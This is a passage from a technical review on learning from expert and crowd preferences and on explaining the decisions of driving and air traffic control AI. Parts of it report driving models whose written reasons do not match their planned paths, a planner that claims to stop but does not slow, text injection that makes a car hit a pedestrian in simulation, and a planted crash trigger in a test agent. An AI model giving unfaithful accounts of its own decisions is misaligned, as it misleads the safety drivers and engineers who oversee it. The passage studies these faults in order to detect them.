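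The team then fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the videos and treated the higher-scoring video in each pair as the right answer. The median rater agreed with these answers 84.1% of the time. A rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues proposed, which experts had written without seeing the data, matched these answers on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. It could not rank 118 pairs, mostly because the experts had set no priority between leaving room on the left and leaving room on the right.

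The experts' written priorities therefore came within about five percentage points of a typical member of the crowd. This suggests the experts and the public wanted much the same from a car, at least in sunny weather on simple roads without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles. The result is weaker evidence that the driving was safe, because the popular answer may not be safe.

### Preferences that come from a simulator

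Bradley-Terry and DPO work the same way whether a person or a program made the choice. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used no human raters in *DriveDPO*. Their planner chooses among 8,192 fixed paths derived from recorded human driving. A simulator scores each path from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress, keeping a time margin before a possible collision, and comfort. The team first trained the planner on a combination of this score and closeness to the human driver's path, then applied DPO.

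Each pair came from 1,024 paths sampled from the planner. The preferred path had the highest combined score. The rejected path was the one closest to the human driver's among those that scored below 30 in the simulator. These pairs trained the planner to distinguish a safe path from an unsafe one that closely resembled good driving.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the planner's test score from 88.8 to 90.0. Using the lowest-scoring path as the rejected example instead gave 89.3, so the choice of pairs mattered. But the test used the same simulator formula that had produced the preferences, so the gain shows that the planner satisfies the formula better and does not show whether people would prefer its driving. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula cannot capture every risk.

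People do not always prefer the human driver's path, so automatically labelling it as preferred can produce wrong labels. *DriveCritic* (2025) reports people's choices between recorded human paths and alternatives. They preferred the human path in 608 of 663 pairs that involved a trade-off between lane-keeping and progress, but in 304 of 503 pairs that differed only in progress. In the second group, an automatic label would have contradicted people's choices about 40% of the time.

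Fang and colleagues used human judgement, collected when safety drivers took over. They trained their model with DPO, using the drivers' corrections as the preferred behaviour. It then succeeded on 50% of the routes in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, compared with 30.62% for DriveDPO. Their model is also much larger than DriveDPO and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not show that human preferences work better than simulated ones.

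### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

An expert's choice is a poor guide for a machine if the expert would choose differently next month. The strongest warning about this comes from MUFASA, a European project on automated advice for air traffic controllers. It tested the value of strategic conformance, meaning that a machine solves a problem the way its operator would. The researchers simulated such a machine by replaying controllers' own solutions and presenting them as the work of automation.

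*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a thesis that includes an edited version of the original 2014 article, describes the study's design. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, three of them trainees. In the first week, they handled short traffic scenarios without advice. Each scenario contained one planned conflict, in which two aircraft would come too close unless the controller changed a heading or speed. The team made 16 scenarios from four originals by rotating them and renaming the entry and exit points.

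In the fourth week, the controllers worked through the scenarios again with the supposed automated adviser. Half of its suggestions replayed the controller's own solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. The team had told them that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and had encouraged them to find solutions they preferred.

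Conformance helped, as controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and responded about a second faster to their own. They also accepted more suggestions in busy traffic, possibly because they had less time to evaluate them. In interviews afterwards, they said they had not recognised the replays.

Yet the controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the figure as 61 of 256, or 23.8%, while the thesis gives 64, or 25%. The thesis also reports 512 suggestions in all, although 16 controllers with 16 assisted scenarios each would have received only 256.

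In the follow-up project, Westin, Hilburn and Borst (2015) looked for the cause by testing whether controllers are inconsistent over time, in *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance*. They gave 14 Swedish participants, nine of them trainees, the same disguised conflict four times. Two aircraft approached each other at right angles and at the same speed, so neither was the obvious one to move. Over the four runs, eight of the 14 participants moved one aircraft twice and the other twice. Timing also varied. For six participants, the earliest and latest interventions were 22 to 35 seconds apart, in a scenario where the aircraft would lose separation after 104 seconds.

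Controllers look more consistent when their solutions are described in less detail. Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, also recorded whether each participant sent the aircraft they moved behind the other one or in front of it. Eleven of the 14 participants each made the same choice every time, including all five experienced controllers, although those five did not all choose the same option.

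The test of whether controllers distrusted automation was inconclusive. The team told the five experienced controllers that some suggestions came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers rejected only one of 20 suggestions, too few to compare rejections by supposed source, and some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer, although the solutions were identical.

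Westin and colleagues conclude that individual variability could explain the original rejections, but they do not show that it did. They also mention that some of the original "replays" were averages of several solutions, so a controller may have rejected a solution they had never used in exactly that form.

Slight inconsistency could explain why the controllers rejected their own solutions, even if they had no distrust of machines. Take a hypothetical case in which each conflict has two possible solutions, and a controller picks the one they would reject on reflection 14% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two judgements disagree when exactly one of them is an error, which has a probability of 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24, close to the observed rejection rate. This does not establish that the controllers' error rate was 14%, because real conflicts have more than two solutions and accepting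 advice differs from choosing freely.

Wrong labels also limit how well a reward model can appear to perform. If 14% of the labels are wrong, a model with perfect judgement will match only 86% of them.

### Choosing raters and questions

Crowds are well suited to judging what other road users find reasonable, since the raters are road users too. Combining their answers removes much of the random error. If three independent raters are each wrong 14% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 5% of the time. But combining answers can't correct a mistake that all the raters make. Developers need experts to judge hazards that take training to recognise, such as the thin margins that instructors noticed in Project Bluebird.

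Ratings also depend on what the raters see. For *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people checked a program's rankings by comparing simplified overhead videos that contained the same information the program had. This is a fair test of the program's reasoning, but it cannot reveal a hazard missing from the program's data.

Choosing between two options is simple, and raters don't have to agree on what a score of 7 means, but the choice does not show whether both options were dangerous. Scores can show this, and developers can convert them into pairs later, as *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* did with ratings of robot movements. *DriveJudge* (2026) describes many pairs in which both paths were safe and differed only in that one car crept forward while the other waited. Forcing raters to choose between such paths adds noise to the data.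 A sensible form would therefore let raters pick the better path or answer "no real difference", and record separately whether each path is acceptable.

Developers should also show some items to the same rater twice, disguised and several weeks apart. With 100 repeated items, they could measure a disagreement rate of 24% to within about 8 percentage points. Repeats also show why a vote is split. If 10 of 14 raters choose one video, all of them may be unsure, or 10 may firmly prefer one video and four the other. Bradley-Terry gives the same scores in both cases, but only the unsure raters will often change their answers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), experts ranked videos of racing cars in small groups, and the researchers kept each repeated preference only once to avoid giving it extra weight. That is reasonable for training if developers measure consistency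 before they discard the repeats.

When raters firmly disagree, a single reward can rank an option above one that most of them prefer. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) cites a proof that, with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward ranks options by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an option to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Suppose six of ten raters rank passing a cyclist briskly first, passing slowly second and waiting last. The other four rank passing slowly first, waiting second and passing briskly last. Passing briskly beats each alternative by six votes to four, but its Borda count is 0.57 and that of passing slowly is 0.63, so the reward favours passing slowly. If the developers had not offered waiting as an option, the reward would have favoured passing briskly.

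If every group of raters prefers one path to another, the learned reward preserves that order. Once an expert has checked that these shared preferences are safe, developers can use them as a common standard and treat the remaining differences as style. They can openly choose one style or train a separate version for each group.

Personal versions make more sense for a driver's preferred following distance than for a control room. Westin notes that controllers work in pairs and hand traffic over to each other, which is easier when they solve problems alike. Westin and colleagues suggest starting with advice close to each controller's own solutions and moving towards better ones as trust grows. MUFASA did not test this, but the later MAHALO experiments studied personalised advice from trained models.

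## Explaining decisions so that experts can find faults

Developers can learn from experts' ratings that a path was poor, but not why the policy chose it. A car that brakes on an empty road may have mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian, relied on an outdated map or copied a nervous demonstrator, and each fault needs a different repair. Developers add explanations to help people tell these causes apart. A good explanation improves the expert's mental model, which is their understanding of why the system acts as it does and what it will do next. It must also be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the decision, not just a plausible one.

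### From odd behaviour to a precise fault

Finding a fault this way often takes several rounds. An expert sees the system do something odd, forms a hypothesis about the cause, and reads the explanation, which may support that hypothesis or suggest another. They then look for a test in which the competing hypotheses predict different behaviour, such as removing an object from the scene or starting the car from a different place. Once the test has ruled out the wrong hypothesis, they can describe the fault precisely enough for engineers to act on it. For example, if a car keeps stopping by a cone, the fault could be in the camera, the map or the planner. Engineers have somewhere to start if the expert can report that the car stops there with or without the cone, and that the planner treats the empty lane as if it held a stopped vehicle.

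Air traffic controllers worked through part of this cycle with Hawk and Falcon, Project Bluebird's two prototype agents. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching the agents run a simulated sector. A display circled the "relevant aircraft", those that limit what the agent can safely do with a selected flight. In one exercise, Hawk marked a flight as relevant because a faster aircraft was behind it. The controllers noticed that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft catching each other up.

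Controllers could not always diagnose a fault from the display. They could not work out why Hawk kept steering another flight that should have gone back to its own navigation. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so they had to guess its intentions from its past instructions. Falcon shows its complete plans for every aircraft, but one controller found this "a lot to interpret". *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool for studying such decisions after the exercise. Controllers can step back through each conflict to see how the agent classified it, which strategy it picked and how the plans changed.

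Being able to choose what to look at seems to matter a great deal. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) planted a fault in a simulated highway car. The car drove normally until a trigger occurred, such as being in a certain lane beside another car, and from then on it tried to crash. Thirteen people with some training in AI had to find the trigger. Eight of them could use drop-down menus to request video clips, such as those that began with the car in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ended with it in lane 4. The other five watched clips that an algorithm had selected as important.

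Six of the eight participants who could request clips revised their first hypothesis, and four of those six got closer to the right answer. Only one of the other five revised hers, and her score fell. Three of the five also gave up the correct trigger for a broader, only partly correct one. With 13 people, these counts are weak evidence by themselves, but those who could not choose their clips complained that they had no way to check their ideas, which may explain the difference. One person who requested clips still grew more confident in a partly correct answer.

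### What each kind of explanation offers

Experts can form hypotheses about faults most quickly when the software highlights the inputs that most affected the output. It can colour parts of a camera image or give each input a score. In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025), a model of traffic around Incheon airport in South Korea scores how strongly each aircraft influences the others. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes similar scores for an aircraft's speed, altitude and position.

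Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that highlighting shows which parts of an image a model uses but not what it has learned to detect there. In one driving model they studied, internal features that responded to a car ahead also affected the model's score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars ahead and traffic lights often appear together in the recordings. Highlighting the car ahead would not have revealed this link. Highlighting also works poorly for things that have no single location, such as the weather.

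Counterfactuals are more helpful for testing because they describe a change that would have led to a different result. But if a failure persists after someone removes an object, the object was not necessary for the failure in that scene, though it may still have been part of one sufficient cause. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash by themselves. Yet removing obstacle 3 does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together is one way to prevent the crash.

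A contrastive explanation compares the chosen action with an alternative. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, added such explanations to a collision-avoidance planner for ships. Their software finds the criterion on which the proposed manoeuvre most outperforms the alternative, and states it in terms a navigator uses, such as how close the ships will pass. Four experienced officers found the explanations helpful for understanding the planner, although they gave the officers more to read and one officer ignored them in a simple encounter. In a harder encounter, three of the four rejected the planner's proposal because they wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that broke the standard collision rules. The planner had no criterion for agreements made by radio, so its explanations could not include them.

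Another approach is to train a simpler stand-in model, often a decision tree, to predict what the policy will do. Experts can then read exact conditions from the tree. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (2025) uses one to find the smallest change that would alter a decision about when to change tyres. These changes involved only 1.63 features of the race on average. In a simulation of the 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix, the tree indicated on lap 10 that an early stop for soft tyres would need about four and a half more laps, which a race strategist can easily compare with their own judgement. However, the tree is a separate model, so it may match the policy in ordinary situations but differ from it in the unusual one that the expert is investigating.

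Concepts describe a decision in terms such as "close to cyclist". Developers can build them into a driving model, as in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), or look for them in an already trained model. Motzkus and Bernhard take the second approach with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity using a limited number of active units at a time. People then look at the scenes that activate each unit most and try to name the unit.

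Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used the same technique and checked the units by editing images. They changed one thing in an image, such as the colour of a traffic light, kept the car's speed and route the same, and recorded which units responded. Groups of units also matched the intended route in 98.3% of scenes, which is unsurprising because the model receives the route as an input. The camera image, including its interactions with the other inputs, accounted for about a third of the variation in the units, so an expert who names a unit from images alone could easily misread it.

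Explanations written as sentences are the easiest to read, and they help most when they describe the circumstances. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) found that people identified the right remedy more often when an explanation included the context than when it named only the failed action. But a language model can write a convincing reason that played no part in the decision. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) contrasts such explanations with CW-Net, which he helped to develop at Motional.

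### How CW-Net puts concepts into the decision

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) forces a planner's choice to pass through named concepts. Researchers at MIT and Motional introduced it in the preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024), and *Nature* published the final version in 2026. The researchers applied it to an existing planner that had learned from expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning.

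The original planner receives a description of the scene *s*, which includes the map, the route and the road users that the perception system has detected. One network, *H*, summarises the scene as a list of numbers, *h* = *H*(*s*). Another, *G*, proposes *k* candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ. An encoder, *E*, combines the scene with each candidate, and a final reward layer, *R*, scores how closely the result resembles human driving:

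*rᵢ* = *R*(*E*(*h*, τᵢ))

The car follows the candidate with the highest score. Kenny and colleagues removed *R* and put two new layers in its place. A concept classifier, *C*, produces a number for each concept, and a new reward layer, *R′*, calculates the score from those numbers:

*cᵢ* = *C*(*E*(*h*, τᵢ))

*r′ᵢ* = *R′*(*cᵢ*)

The car now follows the candidate with the highest *r′*. Because *R′* receives only the concept numbers, any reason for preferring one candidate to another must appear in them. The software converts the chosen trajectory's numbers into percentages and displays them in the car.

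During training, the team froze *H*, *G* and *E* and adjusted only the two new layers, using two objectives at once. The classifier learned to predict labels that describe the type of scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle". According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million examples with several labelled concepts in each scene. Meanwhile, the new reward layer learned to choose the same trajectory as the original planner. If the original planner chose candidate *j*, the usual cross-entropy loss for this is

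−log(exp(*r′ⱼ*) / Σ exp(*r′ᵢ*))

Suppose three candidates have new scores of 3, 1 and 0. The loss is about 0.17 if the original planner chose the first and 2.17 if it chose the second, so training raises the score of whichever candidate the original planner chose. This includes its mistakes, which is useful because the team wants to explain them.

The concepts explain how the new layers score the candidates, but they explain the original planner only as far as it makes the same choices as those layers. They also can't explain why *G* proposed those candidates. The display shows the concepts only for the winning trajectory, but the choice also depends on the other candidates' scores.

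### Three tests in a real car

The team installed CW-Net in a Motional test car with an experienced safety driver, a support engineer and a researcher on board. Tomov describes the planner as an earlier, experimental version with notable gaps. The preprint places all the tests on a closed course or private lot, and MIT News mentions only a private track, but Tomov writes that the car also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas. The three situations below are therefore best treated as private-track results.

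In one test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took the wheel, moved the car further away from them and switched self-driving back on. The concept's probability fell and the car drove off. The driver learned how to free the car, and the engineers had a reason to examine how the planner scores paths near parked vehicles rather than how it handles drop-off zones.

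This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Moving the car may also have changed its position relative to the zone. The team used a variant of CW-Net in this test, so the result may not fully apply to the design described above.

The test with a traffic cone distinguished the hypotheses more clearly. The car reliably stopped next to the cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone to test the driver's explanation, and the car still stopped in the same place. After they aligned the two runs in time, the speed profiles differed by 1.6 on the team's measure and the concept readings by 1.12, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

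The car still stopped without the cone, so the stop did not depend on it. By Yaacov and colleagues' reasoning, this did not prove that the imaginary vehicle was responsible, since something else at that spot might have stopped the car. The stronger evidence is that the concept fed directly into the score, and that across the tests the car tended to slow down when the concept rose above 50%. An engineer could test the connection by holding the concept's value low and checking whether the car drives on. Even without that test, the driver knew to expect a stop at that spot whatever was on the road, and the engineers knew to ask why the planner matched an empty lane to scenes with stopped vehicles.

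The cyclist test matters most for safety because the car appeared to behave correctly. The driver switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist, at whatever speed felt safe, and the car stopped every time. But the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver noticed this, they became more cautious and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

A later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit them. A separate, rule-based backup had overridden the planner and stopped the car. A driver who judged only by results would have grown more confident with every stop, and a takeover log would have shown no problem because the driver never had to intervene.

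Kenny and colleagues also suggest that the training data may have contained too few cyclists, or that the training loss may not have compensated for their rarity. Those are reasonable guesses from the display alone, but collecting more recordings would not help a planner that cannot take in the relevant information. The display helped people find the fault, but identifying what the engineers had to fix required examining the planner's inputs.

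### How far a user can rely on the display

The concepts did not noticeably harm the driving. In closed-loop tests on the nuPlan benchmark, Kenny and colleagues found that CW-Net and the original planner differed by less than 1% on every measure, and Tomov gives the same figure in his account of the work. Similar average scores do not prove that the two planners make the same choice in every scene, but they do show that a planner can be explainable without driving noticeably worse.

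Recognition of the concepts was much weaker. In the preprint, the averages on scenes held out of training were 54% for accuracy, 23% for precision (the share of the classifier's positive predictions that match the label) and 77% for recall (the share of labelled cases it finds). A single concept with exactly these scores would be present in about 164 of 1,000 scenes. The classifier would find it in 126 of those and miss it in 38, but would also report it in 422 scenes that did not contain it. MIT News describes the published system as identifying concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but gives no comparable figures.

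A passenger who took such a display as a description of the road would often be misled. Individual concepts may do better or worse than the average, and a stricter threshold for counting a concept as present would normally reduce false alarms but increase misses. A false alarm can still be useful to an engineer, because the planner uses the same wrong number when it scores the trajectory. For example, the incorrect reading of "approaching stopped vehicle" helped to explain why the car stopped.

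Low precision does cast doubt on the names, though. If a unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" often responds when there isn't one, it may represent something broader, such as any scene in which human drivers tended to slow down. The unit's output would still affect the decision, but an engineer who trusted the label would look for a stopped vehicle that played no part in it. Engineers need separate tests to check whether an explanation's words match what the model computes.

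The preprint also reports an online study in which 120 people saw a simulated version of the events from the three vehicle tests. One group received CW-Net's explanations and the other received generic ones, so that both had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones. This difference is about 1.6 times the typical spread of ratings within a group (Cohen's *d* = 1.58), a very large effect for a study of this kind.

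Some of that effect is unsurprising, because people who read that the car is responding to parked vehicles have a reason to stop blaming the drop-off zone. They might have done the same if the explanation had been false. The team had also chosen three situations in which the explanations proved helpful, so the study can't show how often they would mislead. MIT News describes larger online studies for the published version, based on real scenes from Las Vegas, in which explanations helped people predict more accurately what the car would do. Prediction is a better measure than whether people abandon a wrong belief, since they can do that without forming a correct one.

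None of these results concerns crashes. A better prediction might help a safety driver brake sooner, but only if the driver reads the display in time, and reading it takes attention away from the road. The ship's officers who worked with Jose and colleagues could pause and rewind the situation, yet still reported that explanations added to their workload. For now, the evidence supports CW-Net more strongly as a tool for test drivers and engineers than as a safety feature for ordinary motorists.

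### From a fault to a repair

CW-Net can show that the planner treated an empty lane like a scene with a stopped vehicle, but Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show why. An engineer would next want to know which training examples caused this.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, identified exactly which training events led a very simple driving agent to a decision. The agent learned in a simulator by reinforcement learning and stored the value of every action in a table, so the team could replay its entire training log with chosen events left out. In one case, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. The team traced this to a single moment in training episode 435, when going straight had taken the car off the road. The agent's value for braking was 6.14 points higher than for going straight, but when the team replayed the log without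 that moment, the value for going straight was 1.49 points higher.

The team examined 47 decisions made shortly before an altered version of the agent failed. In 46 of them, removing a few bad experiences, or just the penalties attached to them, made the agent choose the failing action instead. Usually one experience was enough. Removing ordinary experiences also changed the choice in 6 of the 26 cases where the team could try it, so the choice did not always depend on bad experiences alone. The method also depends on the table. In a neural network, every example adjusts parameters that affect many other situations, so engineers can't isolate the effect of one experience as cleanly.

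Engineers can sometimes alter a trained model directly. Motzkus and Bernhard looked for units that had a harmful influence on several of a driving model's internal scores, and switched off three of these units without retraining the model. They tested the altered model on NAVSIM, where each score runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better.

| Measure | Three units on | Three units off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
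| Staying within the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Making progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Part of the gain only makes up for the damage done by adding the autoencoder, which had lowered the model's overall score from 0.524. The rest is still a worthwhile improvement for such a small change. But Motzkus and Bernhard picked the units for their effect on the scores, not because they had identified a mistaken concept, so this is closer to tuning than to repairing a known fault. The altered car also makes less progress. Before accepting the change, a safety driver would want to watch the scenes in which the car now holds back, because hesitating halfway through a junction can be a hazard.

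## Checking that explanations are true and useful

An explanation that misstates why a system acted can lead an engineer to repair the wrong thing. Even a true explanation improves safety only if it helps the people who read it catch more faults or make better decisions. Developers can test whether explanations are true and whether they help, and these tests matter more now that some driving models generate a plausible reason for every manoeuvre.

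### Models that write down their reasons

Researchers call these vision-language-action models. They take in camera images, the car's recent movement and sometimes a text instruction, then produce a written reason and a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives two examples: LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, and Alpamayo, from NVIDIA. Alpamayo 1.5 might write "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" and then plan the next 6.4 seconds. Partly because NVIDIA has released Alpamayo for anyone to run, most tests so far use it, so the results may not apply to LINGO-2.

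NVIDIA reports in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) that an earlier version planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a model that produced only paths. Reinforcement learning then raised the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%. Neither result shows that the written reason caused the path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. A model might drive better because it has learned to write reasons, yet still choose each path from the images alone. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls faithfulness the central challenge for this kind of reasoning.

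### Comparing the reason with the road and the path

The simplest check needs no access to the model's internals. Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes rebuilt from real drives. They first judged the reasons without looking at the paths, counting a reason as reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. Fifty of the 150 failed, 43 of them because they got something in the scene wrong or went beyond what the images showed. Of the reasons for keeping in lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

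Only 74 of the 150 pairs combined a reliable reason with a path that followed it. In another 26, the reason was reliable but the path did not follow it. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74. One person labelled most of the pairs, and the figures do not describe ordinary driving because the scenes were chosen for variety.

Yu and colleagues also built a monitor that uses a language model to check whether each path matches its reason. When the monitor was given only the path's coordinates, it often mistook a bend in the road for a manoeuvre. In one case, the reason was a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the lane curved right. Within the lane, the car had moved left. When the monitor was also given positions relative to the lane, its best version caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false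 alarms.

The same version flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. But the team had already removed the unreliable reasons by hand, which nobody could do in a moving car. Those reasons accompanied eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set.

The problem with bends also affects a more alarming result. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found that when Alpamayo 1.5 gave its direction as left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%). For another model, AutoVLA, the two matched in 66 of 74 (89%). The team judged direction from the end point alone, and a bend can easily hide a small nudge to one side, so Alpamayo's true rate of agreement is probably higher.

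A different method showed low agreement between reasons and paths in rare situations. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether four steering and acceleration actions in each reason matched the path. All four matched in 14% of scenes for Alpamayo 2, the best planner of the ten models compared, and in 50% for the most consistent model. Requiring all four to match is a strict standard; Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of the individual actions.

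Wagner and colleagues then tested whether the stated actions or the planned path was better when the two disagreed. They used a simple model of the car's motion to turn the stated actions into a path, then compared its score with that of the planned path. Leaving out ties, the stated actions scored better 86% of the time for AutoVLA but only 38% for Alpamayo 2. An engineer working on AutoVLA should therefore look first at how the model turns a decision into a path, while one working on Alpamayo 2 should more often doubt the written reason.

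### Changing the reason

A reason and a path can match merely because both depend on the same image. To find out whether the reason affects the path, researchers replace the reason and keep everything else the same.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study at Uber, tested whether the reasons given by the ORION model influenced its driving in the CARLA simulator. ORION's reasons agreed with its speed changes 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. The team then took a reason that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. The distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds fell by 0.437 metres on average. It fell by 0.429 metres when they shuffled the words into nonsense, and by nearly twice as much when they repeated the single word "depicts", so the effect did not come from the text's meaning.

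By contrast, when Alpamayo 1.5 was given a false reason about a car ahead, it travelled 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than it did on the same empty road without that reason. This makes its reasons more informative, but it also means that a wrong reason can cause harm. When the team placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting text saying that the road was clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four runs. Without the text, it always stopped. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Nguyen and colleagues caution that Alpamayo learned from real images, so it may rely more heavily on text in a simulator than on the road.

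Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test on real recordings and added two controls. A model may react to any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit is then

Δ = *d*(edited reason) − *d*(paraphrase)

where *d* is the average distance between the new path and the original one. They also blanked out the cameras to show how far the path moves when the model loses its main source of information.

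| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten to be wrong | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

The presence of text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than its content did. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the content, but even a wrong decision in the text moved its path only about a fifth as far as blank cameras did. ORION's figures come from a different set of recordings.

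The last row also helps to explain an apparent conflict between studies. When Wagner and colleagues hid the reasons from the part of Alpamayo 1.5 that generates paths, the model's planning score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 10. They concluded that the path depends only weakly on the reasoning, whereas Nguyen and colleagues found a strong effect. But hiding a correct reason changes little if the cameras supply the same information. A false reason contradicts the images, so inserting one is a better test of whether the text has any influence, though developers should run both tests.

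### Changing the scene

An explanation should also change when its stated cause disappears. Manalu and colleagues took objects that models had named as reasons, including 157 for Alpamayo 1.5, and edited them out of the camera images. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, but the paths did not always change to match. In one scene, the reason changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed roughly the same.

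In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in simulation, and 58.1% of the paths planned by Alpamayo 1.5 ran into it. A simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the model's internal data whether the road was blocked, and the model's written reason for its plan often named the obstacle. But the distance the model planned to travel depended mainly on the car's recent speed.

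In another test, the team turned a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead so that it stood across the lane. The share of written reasons calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test does not isolate the effect of the text. It does show that a written reason could dangerously mislead a safety driver, who would read that the car was about to stop and might wait too long before braking.

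Cercola and colleagues also supplied the obstacle's exact position and steered path generation away from it, without retraining the model. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. The model could plan a stop, so the weak point was the link between detecting the obstacle and acting on it.

Disturbing the sensors is an easier but weaker test. *Lost in Fog* (2026) reports that when a disturbance altered Alpamayo-R1's explanation, the path moved 21.82 metres on average, compared with 4.13 metres when the explanation stayed the same. A sudden change of explanation could therefore be a useful warning. But fog can degrade the explanation and the path separately, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

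### Rewarding consistency

Developers can train a driving model so that its reasons and paths agree. Foutter and colleagues trained one model to check five links between the scene, a driving model's written reasoning and its path, then rewarded the driving model for passing the checks. In about 20,000 German scenes, 61.4% of its outputs passed all five, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was slightly larger, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17.

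They then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model gave an appropriate reason and a matching response in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 4.6% (about three). The 1.6-fold improvement the paper reports is therefore a difference of about two scenes, and both models failed in more than nine out of ten.

Foutter and colleagues prove that passing such consistency checks is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be faithful. The model could still generate the path first and then a reason to fit it. Rewarding agreement may even encourage this, since changing a sentence can be easier than changing how a car drives. Developers therefore still need to edit the reasons and the scenes after this kind of training.

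### What counts as useful

Explanations can satisfy people, raise their trust, help them predict what the system will do, help them find its faults, or improve their decisions. Researchers often measure satisfaction and trust because a questionnaire is enough, but a fluent, false explanation can raise both. More trust makes people safer only if they trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

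Researchers can check predictions, fault reports and decisions against what happened, which is why all three are relevant to safety. Prediction is the weakest of the three because a safety driver might correctly predict that the car will pass half a metre from a cyclist and see nothing wrong with passing that close.

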